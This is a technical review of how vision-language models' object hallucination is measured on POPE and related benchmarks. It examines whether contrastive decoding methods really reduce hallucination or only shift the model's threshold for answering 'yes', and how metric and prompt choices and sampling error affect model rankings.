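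Yan and colleagues noticed that models sometimes give a correct answer and then add a false explanation. For their benchmark, HQH, they wrote free-form questions about objects, attributes and scenes, and had GPT-4o check the main answer separately from any additional claims. MiniCPM-Llama2-v2.5 got the main answer wrong in 38.0% of its responses, but 52.5% contained a hallucination somewhere. About one response in seven therefore had a correct answer followed by a hallucination, which a test that scores only the "yes" or "no" would miss.

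## Contrastive decoding: where its higher POPE scores came from

Contrastive decoding is a family of methods that change how a trained VLM chooses its words, without further training. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether its higher POPE scores come from models getting better at telling present objects from absent ones or from models answering "yes" on less evidence. The second change can also raise accuracy if the model answered "no" too often before.

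### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, measures the two separately. Each question gives the model some amount of evidence that the object is present. The evidence is stronger on average when the object is there, but the two cases overlap. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is the amount of evidence above which the model says "yes", measured from the average for absent objects. If the evidence follows a normal curve of the same width in both cases, then:

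- recall = Φ(d′ − c)
- false positive rate = Φ(−c)
- d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a value, and z is its inverse. The false positive rate is the share of negative questions answered "yes". (In medicine, "sensitivity" means recall alone.)

The table shows an invented model with a d′ of 2 and three different thresholds. Half the questions are positive.

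| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | F1 | Yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 81.2% | 78.6 | 37.9% |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 84.1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 81.2% | 83.2 | 62.1% |

Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 adds almost three points of accuracy and more than doubles the false positive rate, although the model is no better at telling present objects from absent ones. Lowering it again erases the accuracy gain but reduces F1 very little.

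In a VLM, the evidence is the margin m, which is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Logits are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token, so it outputs "yes" when m is above zero. Adding the same number to every margin has the same effect as moving this threshold, and it uses no information from the image.

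### Subtracting a degraded run

Contrastive decoding runs the model twice, once on the real input and once on a degraded version that is supposed to bring out its hallucinations. It then subtracts the degraded run's logits:

new logit = (1 + α) × real logit − α × degraded logit

For a yes-or-no question, contrastive decoding changes the margin from m to m + α(m − m′), where m′ is the margin in the degraded run and the strength α is usually 1.

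Suppose a photograph shows a plate without a fork, and the model's margin for "fork" is +0.2, a false "yes". If degrading the picture makes the model rely more on its learned association between plates and forks, m′ might be +1.4. The new margin is then 0.2 + (0.2 − 1.4) = −1.0, and the answer becomes "no", as intended. But if the degradation mainly makes objects harder to see, m′ might be −1.6. The new margin is then 0.2 + (0.2 + 1.6) = +2.0, and the model gives the same false "yes" by a wider margin.

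The three best-known versions degrade the input differently.

- Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds random noise to the image. It comes from Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*.
- Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image but puts a misleading role in front of the question, such as "You are a confused object detector". It comes from Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*.
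- Self-introspective decoding (SID) removes most of the image tokens after the model's early layers and keeps those that receive the least attention. It comes from Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Introspective Decoding*.

Subtraction can also promote absurd words, because the degraded run still favors grammatical, sensible words and subtracting its scores penalizes them. All three versions therefore use a plausibility rule, which discards any token whose probability in the real run is less than β times that of the most probable token. β is usually set to 0.1.

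### The case for the methods

Leng and colleagues argued that a VLM relies more on language patterns and common combinations of objects when the image is unclear. As they added noise to a photo of a black banana, the model increasingly favored "yellow" and "green". Noise also made models hallucinate COCO's frequent objects more often. Subtracting the output scores for the noisy image from those for the original should therefore remove the influence of these patterns and keep the information that comes from the image.

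The reported gains on POPE were large. VCD raised accuracy by up to 5.8 points and F1 by up to 7.4. With ICD, Wang and colleagues reported average relative improvements across several measures of 10.5% for MiniGPT-4 and 6.0% for InstructBLIP. Accuracy rose by just under five points for each model. Huo and colleagues thought that noise over the whole image produced untargeted errors, so they designed SID to bring out errors related to the image and the question. SID also needs less computation than two full runs of the model.

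Leng and colleagues' results show that the gains came from different sources in different models. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the accuracy and recall they published for COCO.

| Model and set | Accuracy, without → with VCD | Recall, without → with VCD | False positive rate, without → with VCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 83.3% → 87.7% | 72.8% → 83.3% | 6.2% → 7.8% |
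| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 79.0% → 80.9% | 72.8% → 83.3% | 14.8% → 21.5% |
| InstructBLIP, random | 80.7% → 84.5% | 79.2% → 79.3% | 17.8% → 10.3% |
| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 75.8% → 79.6% | 79.0% → 79.4% | 27.4% → 20.3% |

With VCD, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated more often, and its accuracy rose only because it also found more of the objects that were present. InstructBLIP produced fewer false positives with VCD at about the same recall, which looks like a real improvement in telling present objects from absent ones. But this table compares VCD with sampling, which puts the unmodified model at a disadvantage.

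### What greedy decoding does to the comparison

Under sampling, a model picks its next token at random, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. This adds variety to a story but makes little sense for a yes-or-no question. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5-7B, asked about a cell phone that isn't there, gives "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no" 91.2%. Greedy decoding always answers this question correctly, while sampling answers wrongly 8.8% of the time. Sampling in effect adds random noise to the margin, which lowers sensitivity.

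The plausibility rule removes much of this noise. In the cell phone example, it discards "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, which leaves "no" as the only possible answer. With only two possible answers, the rule discards the weaker one whenever its probability is below about 9%, so the outcome is certain.

Yin and colleagues tested the rule without the subtraction. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on COCO. The VCD column shows results with sampling and the rule.

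| Set | Sampling | Sampling with the rule | VCD | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.6% | 85.4% | 87.8% | 87.1% |
| Popular | 82.4% | 84.1% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Adversarial | 80.2% | 81.8% | 81.1% | 83.6% |
| Average | 82.1% | 83.8% | 84.9% | 85.5% |

In these averages, the rule accounts for 1.7 of the 2.8 points that VCD gains, so Yin and colleagues exaggerate when they write that it accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The comparison with greedy decoding is more damaging to VCD, because turning off sampling raises accuracy by more than VCD does and needs one run instead of two.

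Huo and colleagues had noticed part of this in 2024. In their tests with greedy decoding, the unmodified model scored 88.8% on the random set, compared with 87.8% for VCD and 87.9% for ICD. With sampling and no plausibility rule, VCD and ICD did worse than the unmodified model on both the random and adversarial sets.

SID did beat greedy decoding in the same tests, with 89.3% against 88.8% on the random set and 83.3% against 79.3% on the adversarial set. But Yin and colleagues found that SID lowered accuracy on the adversarial set from 83.6% to 82.3%. The two greedy baselines differ by 4.3 points for the same model and set, which is more than the 4-point gain Huo and colleagues report. Huo and colleagues' SID accuracy and F1 also imply a recall of about 91% on the random set and 79% on the adversarial set. POPE's positive questions are the same in both sets, so something other than the absent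 objects must have differed between those runs.

### More "yes" answers

Yin and colleagues also compared the methods under greedy decoding to separate the effect of the subtraction from the effects of sampling. The table covers two of POPE's sets, one built from COCO and one from GQA. Recall, the false positive rate and d′ are calculated from the published accuracies and yes rates.

| Set and method | Accuracy | Yes rate | Recall | False positive rate | d′ |
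|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random, greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 |
| COCO random, VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 |
| COCO random, SID | 87.9% | 42.3% | 80.2% | 4.4% | 2.56 |
| GQA adversarial, greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% | 1.77 |
| GQA adversarial, VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% | 1.74 |
| GQA adversarial, SID | 79.9% | 57.8% | 87.7% | 27.9% | 1.75 |

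On COCO's random set, VCD found about 130 more of the 1,500 present objects, which raised accuracy even though it also hallucinated about 85 more absent ones, nearly quadrupling the number of hallucinations. VCD also produced more "yes" answers on GQA's adversarial set, but LLaVA already answered "yes" too often there, so accuracy fell. Sensitivity barely changed on GQA and seems to have fallen on COCO, though the COCO estimate depends on only about 30 false positives under greedy decoding.

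LLaVA's original yes rate of 39.2% may have been only slightly too low, because after RePOPE's relabelling only 41.8% of the random set's questions have "yes" as the correct answer.

The push towards "yes" comes from the degraded run. When Yin and colleagues gave LLaVA only the noisy images, its yes rate on COCO's random set fell to 28.2% and its accuracy to 76.7%. Those figures imply a false positive rate of 1.5%, lower than with clean images. The noise hid real objects instead of bringing out imaginary ones, so subtracting the noisy run raised the margin for "yes". This doesn't refute the finding by Leng and colleagues that noise makes models hallucinate common objects, but that effect was evidently too weak on POPE to make false "yes" answers more common. (For SID's reduced input, Yin and colleagues report 79.0% accuracy with a yes rate of 23.6%. That is impossible on a balanced set, where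 such a yes rate limits accuracy to 73.6%.)

Yin and colleagues then built two control methods that only push a model towards "yes". One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close, which is the same as lowering the threshold for "yes". If a gap of less than 0.4 counts as close, the answer becomes "yes" whenever its probability is above 30%. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on COCO, with greedy decoding throughout.

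| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% | 85.5% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.6% |
| SID | 87.9% | 85.1% | 82.3% | 85.1% |
| "Yes" prompt | 87.6% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 85.8% |
| "Yes" when close | 89.6% | 87.3% | 83.6% | 86.8% |

On average, VCD gains less than a tenth of a point over greedy decoding, while the crude rule for close cases gains 1.3 points. For Qwen-VL-Chat, VCD beat the unmodified model by 0.5 to 1.8 points on all three sets, but the rule for close cases did slightly better than VCD on each.

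These controls show that a higher score on these sets is not evidence of fewer hallucinations. They don't prove that VCD works only by moving the threshold, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways. Yin and colleagues conclude that the gains are "entirely unrelated" to hallucination, but that stronger claim needs evidence about how the subtraction affects answers to individual questions.

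### Does the correction depend on the object?

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues looked for that evidence inside LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026). They ran the model on POPE's 9,000 COCO questions and recorded the vectors at each of its 32 layers. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to predict from those vectors whether the object was in the image.

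By layer 8, the classifier gave a random positive question a higher score than a random negative one 95.8% of the time. A second classifier, which used only questions about absent objects, predicted by layer 12 which ones the model would wrongly answer "yes" (97.0%). Because this second classifier predicts the model's answer, its result shows when the mistake forms but doesn't show that the model has any signal that the answer is wrong.

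The 95.8% figure may be too high. POPE's three sets share their positive questions, so unless the researchers kept the copies together when splitting the data, many test questions also appeared in training. The classifier could also have learned that the answer is usually no when POPE asks about a chair. Wen and colleagues trained a detector on a VLM's internal signals, and it still worked fairly well when they moved it from POPE to Pascal VOC photographs, which is useful support for the classifier result.

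Bendre and colleagues next checked whether contrastive decoding uses this information. They took the questions that LLaVA answered "yes" and measured how much each method changed the margin. A useful correction would lower the margin when the object is absent and leave it unchanged when the object is present. In the table, selectivity is the chance that a randomly chosen false "yes" gets a stronger push towards "no", or a weaker push towards "yes", than a randomly chosen correct "yes". A correction unrelated to hallucination would score 50%.

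| Method | Selectivity | Average change, false "yes" | Average change, correct "yes" | False "yes" answers pushed further towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 52.3% | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 63.9% | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 69.1% | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's correction is close to random in this respect. An artificial correction based on the classifier's estimate of whether the object was present scored about 88%, so the test could have detected a selective method. The results are weak partly because the degraded runs still contain much of the information about the object, and subtraction cancels it. This is clearest for ICD, which leaves the image untouched.

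SID pushes both groups towards "yes", but it pushes present objects more than absent ones, which raises sensitivity. Bendre and colleagues dismiss its 69.1% because both groups shift towards "yes", but adding a constant could correct that overall lean. SID's advantage disappears over all 9,000 questions, however. The published accuracies and yes rates imply a d′ of 2.30 for greedy decoding, 2.32 for ICD, 2.23 for SID and 2.08 for VCD.

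The simplest test in the paper replaces the correction with a single constant added to every question's margin. The best constant, +0.84, raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, compared with 85.04% for both VCD and ICD and 85.89% for SID. With this constant, the model answers "yes" whenever that answer has a probability above about 30%, instead of 50%. The result fits the signal detection model fairly well, which predicts an accuracy of Φ(1.15), or 87.5%, at the best threshold for a d′ of 2.30.

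Bendre and colleagues chose the constant on the same questions they used to test it, which favors it slightly, though a single number is unlikely to overfit 9,000 questions by much. In a stricter test that avoids this problem, they replaced VCD's individual corrections with the average of those corrections, +1.23, and accuracy rose from 85.04% to 86.48%. VCD runs the degraded input so that it can correct each question differently, but those differences made it less accurate.

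The constant does not cure hallucination either. It suits COCO, where LLaVA answers "yes" to fewer questions than are labeled "yes". On GQA's adversarial set, a similar rule for close cases, from Yin and colleagues, lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 76.4%.

### The same methods in captions

Leng and colleagues also intended VCD for free descriptions, where there is no obvious equivalent of a general push towards "yes". Bendre and colleagues used CHAIR to score captions of 500 COCO images from three models, two of them much newer than those in the original tests. The table gives the share of captions that mention an absent object.

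| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the plausibility rule | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding has the lowest rate for all three models, and for Qwen and InternVL the plausibility rule gives a lower rate alone than with either kind of subtraction. With 500 captions, sampling error is around four points either way, so small gaps within a column are weak evidence, but the order is similar in each column. The table doesn't include caption length, which can also change these rates.

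In another control, the researchers replaced the corrections in LLaVA's captions with random numbers that had a similar average and spread. Random numbers matched to VCD gave a rate of 51.4%, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself. Those matched to SID gave 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for SID itself.

One result does favor SID. Among the ten most probable tokens at each step, it raised the scores of 58.7% of the real objects in LLaVA's captions and lowered those of 61.2% of the hallucinated ones. This is the intended pattern, but it didn't appear with Qwen or InternVL.

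### Replies and newer variants

Despite this critique, *Beyond Tokens* (2026), an August survey of decoding methods, describes contrastive decoding as effective against object hallucination. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply. They accept much of the criticism of POPE scores but argue that some versions of contrastive decoding do make useful corrections.

Their evidence includes AvisC, a newer method whose degraded run keeps only the image tokens that receive unusually high attention. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's COCO questions, with d′ calculated from the two rates.

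| Method | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% | 2.05 |
| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% | 1.99 |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% | 2.08 |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% | 2.13 |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% | 2.18 |

AvisC finds more objects and hallucinates fewer, so a lower threshold for answering "yes" can't explain its gain. SID is more accurate than AvisC, but partly because it answers "yes" more often. But the baseline again uses sampling. In tests by Bendre and colleagues, greedy decoding reached about 85.5% on the same questions, with a d′ of 2.30, which is better than every method in the table.

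Chen and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions for 2,000 COCO images so that a tendency to say "yes" could not affect the scores. Each question lists one object that is present and four that are absent, and the model answers with a letter. They asked each question five times with the options in different positions and counted it as correct if the model was right at least three times. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2% with VCD but rose to 77.5% with ICD, 81.5% with SID and 83.1% with AvisC. The subtraction raised the present object's score relative to the absent ones in 41.6% of questions for VCD, 74.7% for SID, 93.6% for ICD and 98.3% for AvisC.

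This is the best evidence so far that contrastive decoding can do more than move a threshold, and it is consistent with the critics' view of VCD. But the unmodified model again had to sample its answers. Widening the gap between the right letter and the others makes sampling less likely to pick a wrong one, even when the right letter was already the most likely, so greedy decoding might achieve much of the same gain. A degraded run has less information about the picture, so subtracting its scores will often widen that gap without correcting any mistakes. The results also depend on the model. ICD lowered the accuracy of InstructBLIP's 13-billion-parameter version from 21.8% to 12.8%.

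AvisC's success didn't carry over to descriptions. On AMBER, 48.0% of LLaVA's descriptions contained a hallucination with AvisC and 46.4% without it. SID lowered the share to 39.0%.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Logits* that the plausibility rule mainly repairs damage done by the subtraction. They propose subtracting attention weights, which determine what the model draws on, instead of only the final scores. The method still takes its contrast from a degraded input, so it depends on that input bringing out the right errors.

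Other researchers have dropped the degraded run. Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, add one fixed vector to the model's internal representation of every image. In a preliminary test, vectors fitted to each image lowered the share of captions with a hallucination from 53.0% to 47.8%. A single vector taken from one random image lowered it to 51.4%, with a reported variation of 3.1 points, so this drop may be due to chance. Shi and colleagues warn that steering can make a model so cautious that it leaves things out. On yes-or-no questions, such a vector might also act much like a constant added to the score for "yes" or "no", although its effect can vary from image to image.

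### Controls for a claimed improvement

A method that claims to reduce hallucination on POPE should pass several inexpensive tests.

- It should beat greedy decoding on the same model, prompt and questions. If it uses sampling with a plausibility rule, it should also beat sampling with that rule alone.
- It should beat a constant added to every margin. Researchers should choose the constant on separate questions and give the new method a constant of its own, so that both use their best threshold.
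- Its false positive rate should fall without a matching loss of recall. Accuracy or F1 alone can't show this.
- Its corrections should work better than random numbers with the same average and spread, or than the same corrections shuffled between questions.
- It should help on sets where the model says "yes" too often as well as on sets where it says "no" too often, and the gain should survive corrected labels.

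Yin and colleagues also ask researchers to report how many correct answers a method changes to wrong ones, which an overall score does not show. In the multiple-choice test, SID corrected 288 answers and made 81 correct ones wrong, while ICD corrected 135 and made 8 wrong.

VCD fails the constant test on COCO. On average, it scored slightly higher than greedy decoding in Yin and colleagues' tests but lower in Bendre and colleagues' tests. SID scored 0.4 points higher than greedy decoding in Bendre and colleagues' tests, but a constant equal to SID's average correction scored higher still, at 86.43%. AvisC has the strongest case for better sensitivity, and comparing it with greedy decoding on the same 9,000 questions would be an easy way to test this.

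## Ranking models by POPE score

Most comparisons give each model a single POPE score. These scores can come from different formulas, questions, prompts and rules for reading answers, and changing any of these can shift a score by more than the gap between good models. Even when all of them match, some gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

### Where the scores appear

Many published scores come from evaluation toolkits, programs that put the same questions to many models. VLMEvalKit, described in *A Toolkit for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models*, is one of the largest. Its developers use it to run the OpenVLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that includes POPE, and offer the detailed results for download. EvalScope also includes POPE, with F1 as the main score.

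Other websites collect scores from papers and model reports. LLM Stats lists POPE results for only two models, both from Microsoft. Phi-3.5-vision-instruct scored 86.1% and the newer Phi-4-multimodal-instruct scored 85.6%. The absence of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models is weak evidence that these companies don't publish POPE scores, since such sites miss many results. We also can't tell from it whether any of them used to report POPE scores and stopped.

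Wizwand, another collection, has separate lists for "POPE", "POPE (test)", "POPE Random" and several other labels, some ranked by accuracy and some by F1. The best accuracy on one list called "POPE" is 94.42%, while Qwen3-VL-235B leads another list of the same name, in Wizwand's *Object Hallucination*, with 90.51%. The two lists may not measure the same thing, because 94% accuracy is ordinary for a good model on the random set but would be remarkable as an average of all three sets.

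Wizwand's *Object Hallucination Detection on POPE (test)* table lists April 2026 entries for two smaller Qwen3-VL models alongside figures from recent papers. Wizwand labels the Qwen3-VL result a "final performance score" without specifying whether it is accuracy or F1.

| Model | POPE result | Type of score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90.51 | Accuracy | Wizwand |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 89.5 | Accuracy | Xiao and colleagues |
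| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.99 / 88.60 | Accuracy / F1 | Shi and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 88.6 | Not stated | Wizwand |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.1 | Not stated | Wizwand |
| Phi-4-multimodal-instruct | 85.6 | Not stated | LLM Stats |

The newest models in the table date from 2025. The scores come from different tests with different settings, so they can't be read as a ranking. For example, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scores 1.5 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter version, and the listing includes no explanation for the gap.

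### F1, accuracy and a second kind of F1

On a set with equal numbers of positive and negative questions, F1 is higher than accuracy exactly when the model's yes rate is above 50%. Two papers can therefore rank the same models differently if one reports only F1 and the other only accuracy.

In Shi and colleagues' tests of a steering vector on LLaVA-1.5, the ranking on COCO's random set depends on the metric. Their method has higher accuracy than VCD (87.87% to 86.84%) but a lower F1 score (86.43 to 86.83). Their own table therefore contradicts their claim that the method wins on every dataset, metric and setting.

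The choice between F1 and accuracy also affects the ranking in the results that Neuhaus and Hein published for 17 models. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, which answered "yes" to 58% of POPE's questions, ranks 11th by average F1 on the original labels and 16th by average accuracy.

Some papers use "F1" for a different calculation. *ORIC* (2026), another test of object recognition, calculates one F1 score for "yes" answers and another for "no" answers, then averages the two to get macro F1. The three invented models from the first section show the difference.

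| Model | Accuracy | POPE's F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 80% | 81.8 | 79.8 |
| Cautious | 80% | 77.8 | 79.8 |
| Always "yes" | 50% | 66.7 | 33.3 |

Macro F1 treats the eager and cautious models equally and does not reward always answering "yes". It is arguably the better score, but it is not comparable with an ordinary POPE F1.

### One set, three sets or nine

A single POPE score may be for one set or the average of all three. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO ranks third of the 17 models on the random set, with an F1 of 94.5, but last on the adversarial set, with 83.5. A developer who reported only the random set would therefore give this model an F1 11 points higher than one who reported only the adversarial set.

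The average F1 over the three sets can be calculated in two ways, and the choice determines which model ranks first. One can calculate F1 for each set and average the results, as Neuhaus and Hein do, or add up the counts from all three sets and calculate F1 once.

| Model | Average of the three F1 scores | F1 from pooled counts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.05 | 89.91 | 89.5% |
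| Ovis2-8B | 90.04 | 90.02 | 90.5% |

Pooling lowers InternVL2.5-26B's F1 more because its false positives vary more between the sets. Each additional false positive reduces F1 by less than the one before, so averaging separate scores gives a slightly higher F1 than pooling when false positives vary. Accuracy is the same under both methods because the sets are the same size.

Some papers also include the questions about A-OKVQA and GQA images, which makes nine sets. The steering method of Shi and colleagues raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy by 6.5 points on COCO, 6.0 on A-OKVQA and 3.2 on GQA. Testing only on COCO would have shown about twice the improvement found on GQA. In the GQA comparison, all eight figures for OPERA, a rival method, are identical to the unmodified model's, which looks like a copying error.

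Researchers can also build their own version of POPE with the code from Li and colleagues, which selects 500 photographs by default and lets users change that number, the number of absent objects per photograph and the wording of the question. The resulting test may be called POPE but have nothing else in common with the released questions.

### Instructions and unusable answers

Li and colleagues asked only whether the object was in the image. EvalScope adds "Please answer YES or NO without an explanation", and *DASH* adds a similar sentence to its own questions to make sure the answers are valid. Such instructions reduce rambling answers but may also change how readily a model says "yes". Just rewording the question lowered LLaVA's rejection rate for absent objects from 9% to about zero.

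By default, VLMEvalKit uses the same prompt for every model on a benchmark, although some models have their own preferred format. Its developers state that they did not design it to reproduce the exact figures in other papers. The score a model's developer reports can therefore differ from the leaderboard's score without either being wrong.

A model's score also depends on the program that reads its answers. According to VLMEvalKit's *Quickstart*, the toolkit uses a language model to extract the answer if the user has set up access to one, and otherwise searches the text for "Yes" or "No". The common scoring script described earlier recognizes "No", "no" and "not", but not "NO". If someone used that script with EvalScope's instruction, a model that followed the instruction and answered "NO" to every question would get the same score as a model that always answered "yes".

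When models write out their reasoning before answering, a script that keeps only the first sentence will usually miss the final answer. VLMEvalKit has an option, strongly recommended for these models, to separate the reasoning from the answer, but users have to switch it on.

Some replies contain no usable answer, and no standard rule covers them. Suppose a model clearly answers 2,700 of 3,000 questions and gets 90% of those right, with the 300 unusable replies split evenly between positive and negative questions.

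| Treatment of unusable replies | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90.0% | 90.0 |
| Counted as "yes" | 86.0% | 86.7 |
| Counted as "no" | 86.0% | 85.3 |
| Counted as wrong | 81.0% | 81.0 |

The answers are the same in every row, but the score varies by nine points. Excluding unusable replies is especially misleading if a model gives them mostly on hard questions. A paper should state how many replies were unusable and how it handled them.

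Together, these choices can change a model's score by several points. Shi and colleagues report an average accuracy of 79.8% for unmodified LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's COCO questions, whereas Yin and colleagues report 82.1% with sampling and 85.5% with greedy decoding. If both used sampling, the decoding method can't explain the gap between the two lower figures. A new method can look several points better than an old one just because the old result comes from another paper.

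### The popular rule in recent papers

Some papers that use POPE describe it incorrectly. In the original paper, half of the six questions about each photograph are about absent objects, so the popular set uses the three most frequent absent objects.

Shi and colleagues write instead that the popular set draws on the "top half" of the most frequent categories. They may have taken "half" to refer to COCO's categories rather than the number of questions. If a program picked three absent objects at random from the 40 most frequent categories, only about 8% of the questions would concern a dining table, a car or a chair, compared with 80% in the sample of released questions counted earlier. Shi and colleagues say they used the official benchmark, so the mistake is probably only in the description, but a reader who rebuilt the set from that description would get a very different test.

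Wen and colleagues say only that the popular set selects frequent categories. They also say POPE has 1,500 images, which counts each of the 500 photographs once per set. EvalScope lists 9,000 images, one per question. These counts don't change the score, but they make the test look broader than it is. Neuhaus and Hein describe the rule for the popular set correctly, but they write that each photograph has at least three labelled objects, while Li and colleagues required more than three.

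### How large a gap could be chance?

POPE's photographs are a small sample of the everyday scenes a model might be given. Li and colleagues acknowledge that testing on only part of COCO's validation images may have affected their results. Every score would be slightly different with another 500 photographs.

For a model with accuracy p on n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about

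1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model with 90% accuracy on 3,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 1.1 percentage points. The margin for F1 is almost the same when recall and the true negative rate are both 90%.

However, the questions are not independent, because each photograph has six of them. A dark or crowded picture is likely to cause several mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between errors on the same photograph, the variance is multiplied by about 1 + 5ρ. A modest correlation of 0.1 would widen the margin from 1.1 to 1.3 points. If a model got all six questions about each photograph right or all six wrong, there would be only 500 independent results and the margin would be 2.6 points. Nobody seems to have published the actual correlation, though anyone with a model's individual answers could calculate it.

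Using all three sets helps less than the total of 9,000 questions suggests. For 9,000 independent questions, the margin would be 0.6 points. But the sets share their 1,500 positive questions, so asking those three times adds no information about a model that always gives the same answer. Average accuracy is half recall, based on 1,500 questions, and half the true negative rate, based on at most 4,500. With both rates at 90%, the variance is

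¼ × (0.09 / 1,500 + 0.09 / 4,500) = 0.00002

This gives a margin of 0.9 points, the same as for 4,500 independent questions. The real margin is larger because many negative questions appear in both the popular and adversarial sets, and because all the questions are about the same 500 photographs.

Among the 17 models, first and tenth place are 1.3 points apart in average F1 (90.1 and 88.8). If the two models had been tested on separate samples of this size, the margin of error for the difference would also be about 1.3 points, before accounting for several questions sharing a photograph. Ten equally good models, each tested on its own sample, would typically spread over almost 1.5 points, so the order of the top ten would be little better than random under those conditions.

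The models did answer the same questions, though, which makes their scores easier to compare.

### Comparing answers to the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, a photograph that is hard for both lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong matter. Let b be the number that only model A gets right, and c the number that only model B gets right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c) / n, and a simple test of whether it could be chance, a version of McNemar's test, is

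z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z above about 2, or below −2, would be unusual if the models were equally accurate.

Suppose model A has an accuracy of 91% and model B has 90% on the same 3,000 questions, a difference of 30 correct answers. The table shows how the margin of error on this difference depends on how often only one of the models is right.

| Only A is right | Only B is right | z | 95% margin for the difference |
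|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 45 | 2.7 | 0.7 points |
| 165 | 135 | 1.7 | 1.1 points |
| 273 | 243 | 1.3 | 1.5 points |

The last row shows the result expected if the models' mistakes were unrelated, in which case using the same questions for both brings no advantage. In the first row, the models mostly fail on the same questions, so a one-point lead is good evidence that A is more accurate on questions like these. Two versions of one model, such as LLaVA with and without a new decoding method, often make many of the same mistakes, so this test is well suited to checking small claimed improvements.

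The formula still treats questions as independent. A safer method draws 500 photographs at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the models using all the questions about each photograph drawn. Repeating this several thousand times gives a spread of differences that accounts for the dependence between questions about the same photograph. If the comparison covers all three sets, each draw of a photograph must include its questions from all three.

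A paired comparison needs each model's individual answers, which few papers publish. VLMEvalKit links to a collection of evaluation records as well as the leaderboard's overall results. Records of individual answers would be far more useful for paired comparisons than overall scores reported to another decimal place.

### InternVL2.5-26B and Ovis2-8B

The top two models' average F1 scores are about a hundredth of a point apart, but the models behave very differently. The table uses the counts Neuhaus and Hein published for POPE's original labels.

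| Set | Model | True positive rate (recall) | True negative rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | InternVL2.5-26B | 93.5% | 96.0% | 94.7% | 94.7 |
| Random | Ovis2-8B | 86.0% | 98.5% | 92.3% | 91.7 |
| Popular | InternVL2.5-26B | 93.5% | 84.7% | 89.1% | 89.6 |
| Popular | Ovis2-8B | 86.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 90.1 |
| Adversarial | InternVL2.5-26B | 93.5% | 75.9% | 84.7% | 85.9 |
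| Adversarial | Ovis2-8B | 86.0% | 91.2% | 88.6% | 88.3 |

InternVL ranks first and Ovis second, although InternVL hallucinated almost three times as often according to the labels, with 650 false positives across the three sets compared with 228 for Ovis. Ovis correctly rejected more absent objects in every set, by 38 questions on the random set, 155 on the popular set and 229 on the adversarial set. InternVL found 112 more of the 1,500 objects labelled as present.

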